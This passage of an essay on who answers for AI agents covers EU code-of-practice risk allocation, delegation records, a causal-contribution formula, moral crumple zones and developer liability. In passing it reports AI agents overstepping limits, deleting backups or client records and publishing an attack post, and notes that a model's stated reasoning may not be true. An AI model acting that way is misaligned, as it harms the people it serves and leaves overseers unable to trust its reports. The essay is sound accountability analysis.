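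The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires companies that build the most powerful models to allocate four responsibilities for serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on these allocations because companies most need clarification there. A developer that followed the code would have someone to ask about a decision such as Anthropic's choice to release the less cautious version of Mythos 5.

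### What a delegation record can prove

A register shows who owned an agent. To find out what happened, people also need a log of the agent's actions and a record of who gave it which goal and permissions, when they did so, and which tasks it passed on to other agents. People could have used such records to answer some of the open questions about the attack on Scott Shambaugh: who the operator was, whether the operator ordered the post, and when the line telling the agent not to back down was written.

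Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want to use records like these to calculate responsibility. Their measure of a party's causal contribution is:

Contribution = chance of the harm given what happened − chance of the harm if that party's relevant decisions were removed or neutralised

Suppose the accounting firm's agent had a 60% chance of causing data loss, given how everyone had set it up. If the manager had required approval for cancellations, the chance would have been 10%, so the manager's contribution is 50 percentage points. If the vendor had labelled the backup service as essential, the chance would have been 40%, so the vendor's contribution is 20 points. Each party's responsibility is proportional to its contribution if a reasonably informed person in its position could have foreseen the harm. If both parties meet this condition,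 the manager bears two and a half times as much responsibility as the vendor.

Hu and colleagues also require the shares to add up to 100%, and give any remainder to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example by setting standards or monitoring the system. This avoids Tibebu and Shemtaga's result that some responsibility may belong to nobody. But the rules as stated fix only the ratio between the manager's share and the vendor's. The manager and vendor could hold 50% and 20%, with 30% for institutions, or about 71% and 29%, with nothing for institutions.

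The calculation also needs a baseline, because the result depends on which of the manager's decisions we remove. If we remove the decision to use an agent at all, the chance of losing the data this way falls to zero, and the manager's contribution rises from 50 points to 60. Hu and colleagues call their measure a theoretical anchor that records can only approximate. Even with a perfect log, we would still have to choose which decision to remove, and that choice depends on what the manager should have done.

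A log cannot always show why an agent acted. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a language model's explanation of its reasoning may be plausible without being true. Anthropic found that it had relied too heavily on its models' written reasoning after the security tests. Somebody also has to read the records, which did not happen with the 97 emails at Knight Capital.

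### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to naming a person is that the wrong person may take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the system's reputation. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

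One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, and they stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but after years of automation they had little practice at this. Blaming only the pilots overlooks the people who designed the cockpit and the training.

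Owners of AI agents could easily end up in the same position. Suppose a company makes one employee the owner of 40 agents, each taking 500 actions an hour. That is 20,000 actions an hour, or more than five a second, which is too many for the employee to check. If one agent destroys a client's records, the company can point to the employee's name in the register. If no person used to make these decisions, the company has no experience to show roughly how many one supervisor can oversee, so an overloaded owner may find it hard to prove that the job was impossible.

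Amazon blamed the Kiro incident on "user error", though the company's own controls also seem to have been too weak.

The best reply to Elish is to give the named person power over the system. An owner should have the authority and time to stop the agent, change its permissions and see its records, and should be able to refuse the role without them. The European code moves toward this by requiring developers, according to DG CNECT, to give the people responsible for risks appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. A company that named a risk owner without these resources would be breaking its commitment.

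The same test helps choose the owner. If an employee can only click "approve" while a director decides how many agents to run, the director should own the agents. At Deliveroo, the right owner for the ranking was whoever could change the rule about absences.

An answerable person needs to understand the system as well as have power over it. Knight's engineers could change the router, but they didn't understand the fault and made it worse. A switch also works only if someone can use it in time. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event becomes ineffective with autonomous AI, so regulation has to become more active. If an agent can delete a database in a second, its owner's most useful power is deciding beforehand what it can access.

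### Whether developers escape too easily

A manager at the accounting firm can restrict an agent's permissions but can't retrain the model. Several critics think the law puts too much responsibility on people like this manager and too little on developers. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. Deployers often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026), Rossini also sees essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers.

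Contracts can set out in advance who is answerable. A&O Shearman describes companies that build applications on someone else's model as a "squeezed middle". They may have to compensate their customers but be unable to recover the money from the model's developer if the developer's terms exclude liability.

The usual defence of developers is that they can't know how people will use a general-purpose model. The taskforce compares them to knife manufacturers, who know that some customers will commit crimes with their knives. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread harm. The comparison is even weaker for agents because, unlike a knife, an agent can choose what it does.

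Reed and colleagues give a better answer, which is to keep the regulated user as the main responsible party but give the model's developer and the company that adapts it duties that match their knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The developer knows about the model's failures in testing, the company that adapts it knows what it has changed, and the user knows what the job involves. None of them sees the whole system, so putting the entire burden on one party makes it liable for things it can neither know nor control.

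Existing negligence law may be able to do some of this. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of using it to hold the developers of these models liable. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) criticises scholars who assume that AI is too disruptive for ordinary liability, and notes that human decisions are imperfect too. A developer can't foresee that an accounting firm in Ohio will lose its backups, but it can test whether its model tends to take drastic steps, and a court can judge whether it tested carefully. The firm can be expected to know that its backups matter.

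The product directive instead lets an injured person collect full compensation from one liable company and leaves the companies to settle their shares. This suits a family that only wants to be paid for its lost photographs, but the company that pays may need the developer's help to explain why the agent deleted them.
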